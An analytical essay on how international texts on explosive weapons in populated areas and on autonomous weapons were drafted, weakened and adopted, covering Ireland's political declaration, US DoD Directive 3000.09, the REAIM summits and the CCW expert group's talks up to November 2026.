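Bombs, shells and rockets are standard equipment in every army, and they do far more harm to civilians in a town than in open country. According to Acheson (2021), *Report on the March 2021 consultations on a political declaration*, civilians make up 90% of the casualties when armies use these weapons in populated areas. Strikes also cause indirect harm, which diplomats call "reverberating effects". For example, a strike on a power line can stop the pumps that supply a hospital with water.

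Campaigners in the International Network on Explosive Weapons (INEW) could not hope to ban weapons this common, so they tried to change where armies use them. They focused on weapons with "wide area effects", which cause harm well beyond the target because the explosion is large, the weapon is inaccurate or many rounds land at once.

Ireland launched the process in November 2019, after a conference in Vienna on protecting civilians, according to the ICRC. The talks took place in Geneva but outside the CCW, so no member could block them under its consensus rule. UNODA's *The Political Declaration* lists UN member states, the UN, the ICRC and civil society groups, including INEW, among the participants. Ireland's foreign ministry published governments' marked-up copies of the drafts, so outsiders can see some of the changes each government wanted.

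In the drafts, the armed forces' main role is to carry out the promises. The *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians*, which Ireland circulated in March 2020, would have had them train on the law, estimate foreseeable harm before an attack and share good practice with other forces. It also suggested that a working group agree a "toolbox" for exchanges between militaries. Officers would therefore have had more say than campaigners over how to apply the text, though campaigners had more influence over whether it existed.

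### What happened to "avoid" and "wide area effects"

The ICRC and the wider Red Cross movement ask armies to avoid using heavy explosive weapons in populated areas. Ireland's first draft, in March 2020, already asked them only to restrict the use of such weapons, so the weaker verb was not a later concession to military powers. Under paragraph 3.3, armed forces would "avoid civilian harm by restricting the use" of weapons with wide area effects. The paragraph also applied only to weapons whose effects reached beyond the immediate area of a military objective.

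The final text did not restore the stronger commitment. INEW (2022) summarised it as committing states "to impose limits on their use", and ICRC (2025) described it as the first instrument in which states committed to "curb" the use of these weapons. In the same paper, the ICRC repeated its own call to avoid them, which suggests that the declaration had not settled the point.

The phrase "wide area effects" had a more eventful history.

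| Version | How the title describes the harm | Weapons in the title | Weapons in paragraph 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Harm "arising from" use | Explosive weapons | Explosive weapons with wide area effects |
| January 2021 | Consequences that "can arise from" use | Explosive weapons with wide area effects | Explosive weapons with wide area effects |
| March 2022 | Consequences "arising from" use | Explosive weapons | Explosive weapons |
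| June 2022, final | Consequences "arising from" use | Explosive weapons | Explosive weapons, with explosive power among the factors that raise the risk |

The American comments on the second version help to explain the change. The United States put square brackets, which diplomats usually use to mark words they do not accept, around "with wide area effects" in the opening paragraphs of Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs' *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* (2021). New Zealand's comments, which the department also published, left the phrase unchanged in the same paragraphs. The *Draft Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* (2022), circulated that March, no longer had the phrase in its title or in paragraph 1.2.

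This is good evidence that the United States wanted the phrase out, but other governments may have asked for the same thing, and some supporters of the declaration may have welcomed a title that covered every explosive weapon. The United States also wanted two other changes to the same opening paragraph, and neither appears there in the 2022 drafts. It wanted to say that risks to civilians "can" increase, where Ireland had written that they "have increased". It also wanted to list the placement of military objectives near civilians as a cause of the harm, which would have shifted some of the blame to defenders. Australia's comments on the site of Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs proposed changing "arising" in the title to "which can arise", but the final title kept "arising".

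Dropping "wide area effects" made the declaration cover more weapons but commit states to less. An army can plan around a commitment limited to weapons with wide area effects, such as large aircraft bombs or salvos of unguided rockets. A commitment on all explosive weapons also covers hand grenades, which no army will promise to keep out of street fighting, so negotiators who choose the wider category have to make the promise depend on circumstances. The final *Political Declaration on Strengthening the Protection of Civilians* still mentions a weapon's explosive power, but as a factor that adds to the risk.

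Governments that had stayed out of the earlier treaties could support the declaration. The United States and South Korea are not in the mine treaty or the cluster munitions treaty, yet both were among the states that INEW listed at the final session in June 2022 as having expressed support for the text or announced that they would endorse it (Varella 2022, *States agree to final text of political declaration*). Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Docherty thanked Ireland for a "transparent, inclusive, and effective process" and argued that the text went beyond restating existing law (Docherty 2022, *Final Consultations on a Political Declaration on the Use of Explosive Weapons*). Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the declaration and had reason to present it as a success, but it had also criticised the laser protocol severely, so its approval has some weight.

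### Follow-up to San José

In Dublin in November 2022, 83 countries adopted the declaration on explosive weapons, according to the Irish government's *Protecting Civilians in Urban Warfare*. Supporters met in Oslo in April 2024 and in San José, Costa Rica, from 18 to 20 November 2025. After the San José meeting, the demining charity MAG reported that Honduras and Thailand had brought the total to 90, so support has grown slowly, by seven countries in three years.

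UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, records that defence ministries and members of armed forces attended the San José conference alongside diplomats. Campaigners remained partners. INEW spoke at the opening ceremony, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents of the Second International Conference of the EWIPA Declaration* page lists an assessment of implementation by the Explosive Weapons Monitor, a campaigners' research project. The outcome statement came from a group of "champion states", not the whole conference.

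Governments do not agree about what they have promised. The Explosive Weapons Monitor reports that Chile has argued that states should treat the main paragraph as a clear-cut commitment to avoid using explosive weapons with wide area effects in populated areas. That reading brings back both expressions that campaigners failed to get. Chile can apply this reading to its own forces but cannot hold other governments to it, because the declaration is not binding and its text does not plainly include that commitment.

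Evidence that armies fight differently because of the declaration is hard to find. Shortly before the San José meeting, the Dutch peace organisation PAX was still calling on governments to turn their commitments into concrete measures (*States must step up action against bombing and shelling*, 2025). The ICRC wrote the same month that warring parties "routinely bomb and shell towns and cities". It was writing about all warring parties, including those that never endorsed the declaration, so this does not prove that the declaration has failed. A fair test would compare how often an endorsing army used large bombs and unguided rockets in towns before and after 2022, but only the army has most of those figures. Ireland's first draft asked states to collect data on civilian harm from their own operations but to share it only "where appropriate".

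### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued its policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023. The current text, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is an internal order. Campaigners had no formal role in applying it, and only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces may belong to the working group it created to advise on reviews.

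The directive's central rule requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Its long glossary defines terms such as "failure", "operator" and "unintended engagement", but not this phrase. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and that "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy. A commander might satisfy the rule by choosing when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

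The directive's practical effect comes mostly from its definitions. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can choose its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage" targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Suppose a drone is circling over a valley. If a soldier picks out one column of tanks for it to attack, it is semi-autonomous. If the soldier tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the directive does not treat a model of tank as a specific target group. The same drone might be able to do both, so its classification depends largely on what the Pentagon intends it to do, much as a laser weapon's status under the laser protocol depended on its designer's intent.

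Before formal development, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition.

In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. The officials also need a plan for realistic testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want trained operators, test results rather than a test plan, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended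 ways.

A weapon that has passed both reviews must repeat them if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This suits AI better than a single inspection would, because new software can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. But the directive sets no threshold for a substantial change.

The directive also sets no failure rate. It requires the under secretary for research to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Officials choose the figure and the directive does not oblige them to publish it, whereas the cluster munition negotiators had to argue about a 1% failure rate in public.

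### What escapes senior review

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. Software that recommends targets to an officer may therefore fall outside it, or count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require changing the definition.

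Four groups of weapons come under the directive but skip the senior review:

| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which the Pentagon intends them to work autonomously |
| Defences of bases, and of vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard | An operator supervises; targets are materiel; the purpose is to intercept urgent or overwhelming attacks |
| Defences of deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles | An operator supervises; targets are materiel |
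| Weapons using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Targets are materiel |

The case for the second exemption is strong. A ship's crew facing a dozen missiles has no time to approve each shot, and a slow approval process for the defences could cost lives. The third exemption is looser because it omits the condition about urgent or overwhelming attacks. As worded, it could exempt an armed drone boat that fires autonomously to defend itself in less desperate situations from the senior review, provided that an operator could step in.

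"Materiel" means equipment, so these exemptions do not cover weapons aimed at people. But equipment can have people inside it, as a patrol boat does. The laser protocol's exemption for "optical equipment" raised the same difficulty, because someone was often looking through the equipment. The law of war still applies to any attack on the boat, and the directive still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

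In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, including the approvals and the checks attached to them, if one of the four officials involved asks. The directive's general rule about human judgement and the separate duty to carry out legal reviews still apply.

Outsiders cannot tell how much these exemptions matter. The directive requires the Pentagon to write rules for recording each decision that a weapon does not need the senior review, but those records are internal. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The review could be strict, as CSIS believes, or officials could label most weapons semi-autonomous. Publishing the total numbers of approvals, refusals, exemptions and waivers would help settle this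 without revealing any weapon's design.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite of the US directive on weapon autonomy grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The additions included a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the directive for not fixing the 2012 version's shortcomings, and noted that it would last no more than ten years. The time limit is a fair objection to treating an internal policy as a substitute for a treaty. The flow chart is still of some use, because program offices are more likely to ignore a rule when they do not know whether it applies.

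### The directive's uncertain status

The Pentagon's commitment to the phrase about human judgement weakened in 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January departmental memo prioritising rapid adoption of AI "apparently removed" the requirement. The word "apparently" matters because the memo did not replace the directive, which was still on the books when President Trump ordered a new version in June.

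That order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The deadline fell in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The order requires the update to respect "the chain of command and operational authorities" and AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but it does not mention human judgement. The new text might therefore let a commander keep full authority over a weapon without requiring anyone to judge its individual attacks, although the Pentagon remains free to keep the old phrase.

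Annual review has some merit, because the 2012 text stood for more than ten years while the technology changed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the Pentagon should use the update to tighten its definitions. But annual review also gives every administration a regular chance to drop a safeguard.

The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply its AI principles. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to congressional auditors cited in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

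### How Pentagon wording travelled

American allies have adopted some of the Pentagon's language. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats. Under the first, its staff will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's principles of October 2021 also call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. The identical wording, 20 months later in an alliance that the United States leads, is strong evidence of copying.

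The British wording is different. The Cove quotes one policy that requires "appropriate human oversight" and a wider framework that uses the phrase "meaningful human control". "Control" suggests that somebody can still intervene after launch, whereas a commander can exercise "judgement" beforehand. The choice between these words has also been central to the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

In 2023 the United States took its approach directly to other governments with a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy. It published a first version in February, a few weeks after reissuing the directive, and a revised one in November. Washington wrote its text first and then collected endorsements, whereas Ireland had opened its drafts to comment for more than two years before seeking endorsements.

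The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may end up in American law. A Senate defence bill used it in June 2026 and would also have barred AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. If Congress passed such a clause, the Pentagon could no longer drop the phrase by issuing a memo, though it could still decide what "appropriate" means.

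### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. An expert commission that came out of the first summit published its report in 2025. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, more than 50 countries supported the Hague "Call to Action" and more than 60 supported the Seoul "Blueprint for Action".

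Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the "Pathways to Action" there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Ukraine and Pakistan. Russia, India and Israel are not on the list, and neither are Poland and the three Baltic states, which have all left the mine treaty.

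China and the United States also declined. The United States had endorsed the Seoul document, and RSIS notes that every earlier summit text had the support of at least one of the two countries. RSIS doubts whether there will be a fourth summit, and thinks any future meeting would have to do more than produce another document.

The Spanish text would have committed a military power to very little. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. Governments are to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide what to withhold. The version published by Spain's Foreign Ministry "invites" stakeholders, including companies, universities and civil society as well as states, to act on the principles "as applicable". Ireland's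 first draft on explosive weapons was firmer because it began its list of actions with "we will" and made governments answerable for their own armed forces.

Heavy demands are therefore probably not why the Spanish text lost support. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements (Waldersee 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*). The American refusal also fits the Pentagon's push in the January memo to adopt AI faster, though the timing alone does not prove a connection.

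### Do declarations keep more technical detail?

The explosive weapons declaration lost its main technical category before anyone signed it, and the military AI summit texts contain no definitions comparable to those in Directive 3000.09. Treaty negotiators argue over small details because they have legal consequences. Norway wanted a minimum weight for submunitions because weapons on the wrong side of that limit would be illegal. A declaration isn't binding, so states gain little from changing a definition and have little reason to include one.

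Directive 3000.09 is not binding on any state, yet it is the most technical of these texts, because program managers have to know whether a particular missile needs three signatures. Precise wording seems to survive when somebody has to apply it to a particular weapon, whether or not the text is a treaty. The directive is still vague about "appropriate" human judgement, where precision would have limited what the Pentagon could build.

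Declarations are easier for governments to join than treaties. They rarely need an exclusion list, because they ban nothing, and phrases such as "as applicable" and "where appropriate" similarly limit what governments commit to. A government can keep its whole arsenal and still endorse the text. This brought the United States into a declaration on explosive weapons, when it would probably not have joined a treaty.

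A non-binding declaration can still be useful if it commits governments to producing information. Under Ireland's March 2020 draft, states would collect figures on civilian harm, meet regularly and consider further measures. Published figures give campaigners something to check, as the dud counts in Lebanon did for cluster munitions. Without them, critics can only compare an army's conduct with a promise that each government interprets for itself.

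## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2014 to 2026

CCW members first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. At their 2016 review conference they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a single draft that his team revised after each round of talks. The group adopted the final version in September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

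### How "meaningful" dropped out

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in 2013. It wanted the word "meaningful" to rule out token control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a screen prompts them is technically part of the decision, but may know nothing about the target.

Many governments adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", but others disliked it, partly because "meaningful" has no settled legal definition. Instead of "control", the United States preferred "judgement", the word used in its own directive on autonomy in weapons.

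The chair's drafts combined the two vocabularies. The July 2024 version referred to "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". By November 2024 "control" had replaced "involvement". The version of 18 December 2025, published as the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, the official name in Geneva), has "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is as open-ended as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" because it allows the human role to vary. A ship's crew under missile attack, for example, could do less for each target than a commander sending drones over a town.

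Campaigners accepted the new words fairly readily. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treated the compromise phrase as equivalent to its own. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argued in January that the substance mattered more than the term. Not everyone agreed, and UNODA's list of side events (2026) includes one on 1 September 2026, co-organised by the peace group PEACEMOMO, whose title mentions "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), its statement during the November conference, kept the original phrase in its headline.

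Campaigners lost more when the rule on human control changed. The November 2024 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. The December 2025 draft describes such judgement and control as "needed" and lists measures through which states "should" ensure it. Human Rights Watch objected that these duties did not make clear that a weapon without such control should be banned.

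By September 2026 the word order had changed again. When in den Bosch presented the adopted report to a preparatory meeting for the review conference, he used the phrase "control and human judgment", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye had used the same words a few days earlier. This order places "human" before "judgment" but not before "control", so a government could argue that software may do the controlling once a person has exercised judgement. Human Rights Watch reads the report as requiring both human control and human judgement. That is the more natural reading, but the old order left less room for argument.

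### The Red Cross's two-part approach

In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For all others, it proposed limiting the kinds of target, the duration and area of operation, and the number of attacks, and requiring that a person be able to intervene.

By 2026 governments that disagreed on most other points accepted this structure, which diplomats call the "two-tier approach", but they still disputed what belonged in each tier. On 3 September Switzerland listed the structure among three tests for the latest draft, and the United States replied that the draft seemed to meet that test. Both statements are in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of machine-generated transcripts of the last session.

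The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with IHL, all of which existing law already prohibits. Another paragraph prohibited use if the weapon's effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The general law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit, but "anticipated" makes explicit that the user must also be able to foresee them, which is a demanding test for a weapon that picks its own targets. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), circulated in August, called this paragraph essential.

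In the same paper, the ICRC asked for two rules that go beyond existing law. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC took these words almost directly from the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. But the treaty covers mines "designed" to work that way, while the ICRC's clause covers weapons "designed or used" that way, so a weapon would not be exempt just because its manufacturer said it was intended for something else.

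The ICRC gave three main reasons. A machine would struggle to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and attacking either is illegal. Police and security forces might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them.

Soldiers are lawful targets, so a government could reply to the ICRC that sending a weapon against an isolated trench with no civilians nearby would break no rule. That answers the concern about civilians but not the one about surrender, because soldiers in any trench can surrender. The disagreement therefore depends on whether software can recognise surrender and injury reliably enough, which engineers could test. The ICRC's claim is stronger as a judgement about realistic combat today, as the ICRC presents it in its paper, than as a permanent rule.

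The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". IHL allows attacks on an object because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, but a civilian bus becomes a target only while it carries soldiers. If the bus goes back to its normal route before the weapon arrives, the weapon may kill civilian passengers. Limiting autonomous weapons to tanks, warships, missiles and military radars would greatly reduce that risk.

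The restriction would put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy travelled in civilian vans and pick-ups. But the group's description of an autonomous weapon excludes weapons that attack a particular target chosen by a person, so an operator could still fire a guided missile at one identified van. The restriction would apply only to weapons that search for targets of a given kind.

According to the ICRC, the May 2025 draft included this restriction. The December draft had a weaker version, which would "restrict their use to military objects". "Military objects" is not a standard term in international humanitarian law. The ICRC read it as meaning objects that are military by nature, but a government could argue that a van carrying ammunition is a military object too. Even this weaker version had been removed by July 2026.

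### Two exemptions in the December 2025 draft

The December draft opened with a provisional description of an autonomous weapon. A sub-paragraph allowed for later changes, including the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

An earlier draft, from July 2024, explicitly excluded autonomous systems that are not weapons, remote-controlled munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. Article 36 agreed that most of these fell outside the subject, but pointed out that mines fit the draft's description of an autonomous weapon. Governments could debate such a list item by item. The December wording named no exclusions, so any government could accept the description and still hope to exempt its own missile defences or loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) later.

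The sub-paragraph was still in the text in the last days of the talks, as paragraph 25(c). In a statement on 4 September, Türkiye cited it as meaning that the description is "without prejudice to future understandings". Türkiye did not mention the exclusion of types of system and had little need to, because a description that is open to future understandings is also open to future exclusions.

The December draft also contained a retention clause. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, but could keep, acquire or transfer the "minimum quantity necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures. They had to destroy these weapons when they no longer needed them.

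The drafters clearly had the mine and cluster munition treaties in mind. Their draft was looser in omitting the word "absolutely" before "necessary" and the annual reports those treaties require, but its duty to destroy surplus weapons was stricter.

The clause also suits autonomous weapons less well than mines. An inspector can count 1,500 mines in a depot, but a "minimum quantity" means little if an engineer can copy the software that makes a drone unlawful. The ban it qualified would have had little practical effect, because it covered only weapons that cannot be used lawfully, and no defence ministry is likely to admit to owning one. On 3 September, in den Bosch deleted the whole paragraph, removing both the ban and the retention clause.

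### From the December draft to the adopted report

The chair's team circulated a revised rolling text on 5 June 2026 and put it into a draft report on 7 July. It issued more suggestions on 11 August and a second draft report on 3 September, the fourth day of the last session.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report | How it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an autonomous weapon is | One that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening | Kept; depends on what the system "is capable of" | Delegations rejected tests based on design purpose |
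| Effects that cannot be anticipated and limited | Use prohibited | Kept | In the July draft as paragraph 32 |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept, with the emphasis on "control and human judgement" | Delegates negotiated it in informal evening meetings |
| Making, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain", with a retention clause | Cut | The chair deleted it on 3 September |
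| Design and development | The rules "must be taken into account" at both stages | References cut | Cut by the end of the September session |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Cut | Cut by the end of the September session |
| Law other than IHL | "International law, in particular IHL" | Narrower | See below |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not named | Not named | In the July draft; cut in September |
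| Restriction to military targets | "Military objects" | Cut | Gone by July |
| Ban on targeting people | Absent | Absent | The ICRC asked for it in August |

The references to design and development matter because an army can do little to change a weapon's basic behaviour after buying it. The December draft would have required engineers to take the prohibitions into account while building the system. The adopted report does keep a paragraph on legal reviews. Additional Protocol I already requires such reviews during development, but the United States and Türkiye are not parties to it.

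Human Rights Watch reports that the final version narrows the scope from all international law to IHL alone. In den Bosch described the human role slightly differently, as ensuring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law, since the International Court of Justice has held that human rights law continues to apply in wartime. On either reading, the text no longer covers police use outside war, one of the ICRC's main concerns.

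The July draft required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be predictable and reliable, meaning that they behave as operators expect in given conditions and seldom fail. Their operation also had to be traceable and explainable, so that investigators could reconstruct what a weapon did from its records and find out why. The ICRC read these requirements together with the ban on effects that cannot be anticipated, because a commander who does not know how a weapon behaves cannot anticipate its effects.

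The requirements for reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability disappeared in stages. According to United Nations transcripts, on the afternoon of 3 September Chile complained that the new draft no longer treated explainability on a par with the other three, while Peru still praised the provisions on those three. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version mentions none of the four.

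In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the final text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. That keeps part of the idea but would be harder to enforce. Testers can measure how often a weapon fails, as the Norwegian laboratory did with cluster munitions, but it is difficult to prove that an operator did not understand a weapon.

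### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Delegations spent much of the final week on paragraph 25, the description of an autonomous weapon, because it determines what the rest of the text covers. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record on 4 September, before the adoption, that the group understood the description to depend on a system's capability, regardless of the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to include such criteria and had not adopted them. Ireland had called the inclusion of "design" another loophole.

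The Geneva description depends on what a weapon can do, whereas the laser protocol, the mine treaty and the Pentagon's directive all rely on design or intention. Under it, a drone that can hunt for its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if its manual tells operators not to use that mode. This makes it much harder to exempt a weapon by labelling. The disadvantage is that the description also covers many existing air defences, which probably explains why governments wanted to keep room for exclusions.

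South Korea wanted the main sentence of the description to mention lethal force or causing death. Panama objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in IHL, which protects people from injury as well as death. New Zealand warned that the change could conflict with a later sub-paragraph, which says that a system is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing anyone. The group kept that sub-paragraph.

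The most important exclusion was in the second sentence of paragraph 25(a), which takes a weapon out of the description if a person has chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets". This protects "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target the operator has already picked. Under the paragraph's first sentence, a weapon stays within the description even if a person has set the characteristics of its targets.

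Several delegations thought the second sentence went too far. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland argued on 31 August that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. If a soldier launches a weapon at a column of military lorries and it takes forty minutes to arrive, an ambulance may have joined the column by then. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Panama, Nigeria and Ireland supported this, while Germany and New Zealand were open to it.

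The ICRC asked for "group of specific targets" instead of the chair's "specific group of targets". Bangladesh explained that a "specific group" could let the weapon pick individual targets from a broader category, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a person has determined each one. Panama, Colombia and New Zealand also favoured the ICRC's order. Spain wanted to keep the chair's order, and South Korea thought the extra word was redundant but could accept the chair's text.

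The chair's order prevailed, with an explanation. In den Bosch recorded that the people planning or carrying out the attack must themselves determine the group of targets, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category of target, it still counts as autonomous. The Pentagon's directive draws almost the same line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

The explanation meets much of the ICRC's concern, because under it a category cannot count as a group. But it does not require anyone to choose each vehicle in the formation, and it sets no limit on the time between the choice and the strike. It is also only an oral statement by the chair, so a government that dislikes it can ignore it unless it becomes law. Negotiators have turned such statements into law before, as when Austria built one into the mine treaty's definition.

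### Who asked for the cuts

It is much clearer from the records who regretted each deletion than who demanded it. When in den Bosch, the chair, introduced the draft of 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacture and stockpiling because it sounded like a treaty. "Should" would have weakened duties that states already have, so he removed the paragraph. Austria, Brazil, Belgium, Cuba, Chile, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted this. In the statements that followed, no delegation said it had sought the deletion.

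Some delegations objected to the four engineering requirements because they did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL. In den Bosch did not name those delegations, but the United States described its remaining concern in similar terms that same day. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to make clear when something was not a legal principle. India wanted more work on whether the risk-reduction measures were practical. Russia wanted "fine-tuning" but gave no details in its first reaction.

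Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes. It was campaigning for a treaty, so it is not neutral, but Austria gave a similar account at the preparatory meeting, blaming a few delegations for fundamental last-minute changes. Given these accounts and the American remarks, the United States probably wanted the four requirements removed. The evidence does not show whether Russia or the United States asked for each cut, and other delegations may also have pushed for them.

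The paragraphs on the human role are even harder to trace, because in den Bosch moved them to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. The formal session resumed the next afternoon, when the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting continue past its deadline without officially exceeding it. This explains why EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of 5 September.

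Supporters of a strong text had warned that they might not accept further cuts. Switzerland called the draft of 3 September a "minimum substantive basis" and said that more deletions could jeopardise the whole package. Norway called it a "razor-thin landing zone". The group then cut the engineering requirements, and nobody blocked the report. Under consensus any state can refuse, but the states that wanted a treaty had more to lose from a failed session, so their threats to refuse were less credible than those of states that did not want one.

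Some governments also put limits on what they were agreeing to. Türkiye announced on 4 September that it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It interpreted the references to control and human judgement as requiring neither a new legal standard nor constant direct control over a weapon. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

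### When observers may speak

Russia kept objecting to campaigners at CCW meetings through the group's final session. In November 2025, states cut their annual meeting to one day, and observers were again an issue, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

On 31 August 2026 Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the chair applied them to outside organisations in the same way as at the previous session. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia's agreement would lapse and the group would have to reopen the question if those organisations "politicised" the work or accused a state. Russia also insisted that the arrangement set no precedent. The chair, In den Bosch, answered that the meeting would have a technical debate and promised to uphold the rights of delegations.

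Observers could still speak under the condition, but some evidence became risky to present. A campaigner could discuss definitions, while describing how a particular army had used an autonomous drone might have taken up several hours of a session with only 30 hours of meeting time. The campaigners against cluster munitions had depended on that kind of evidence, naming places in Lebanon and the forces that had shelled them.

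Observers still had some influence. The ICRC's suggestion on "specific targets" drew support from at least four delegations. UNODA lists five working papers for 2026, including one from the ICRC and one from the Human Flag Association, so outside bodies could at least put a paper on the group's record. On 24 June, In den Bosch held a separate consultation with observers, after two rounds with member states. This was useful to the observers, but they heard the states' objections second-hand.

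### The November 2026 review conference

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A Stop Killer Robots briefing (2026) put the total above 70 the following August, including 66 CCW members. Human Rights Watch counted 76 in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a count of 98 halfway through the 16–20 November review conference. This last figure measures support for a binding instrument rather than for the text itself, so it is not quite comparable with the others.

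Russia had said at the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It welcomed a new mandate for the expert group as long as the group remained a forum for discussion, and it opposed moving the subject elsewhere.

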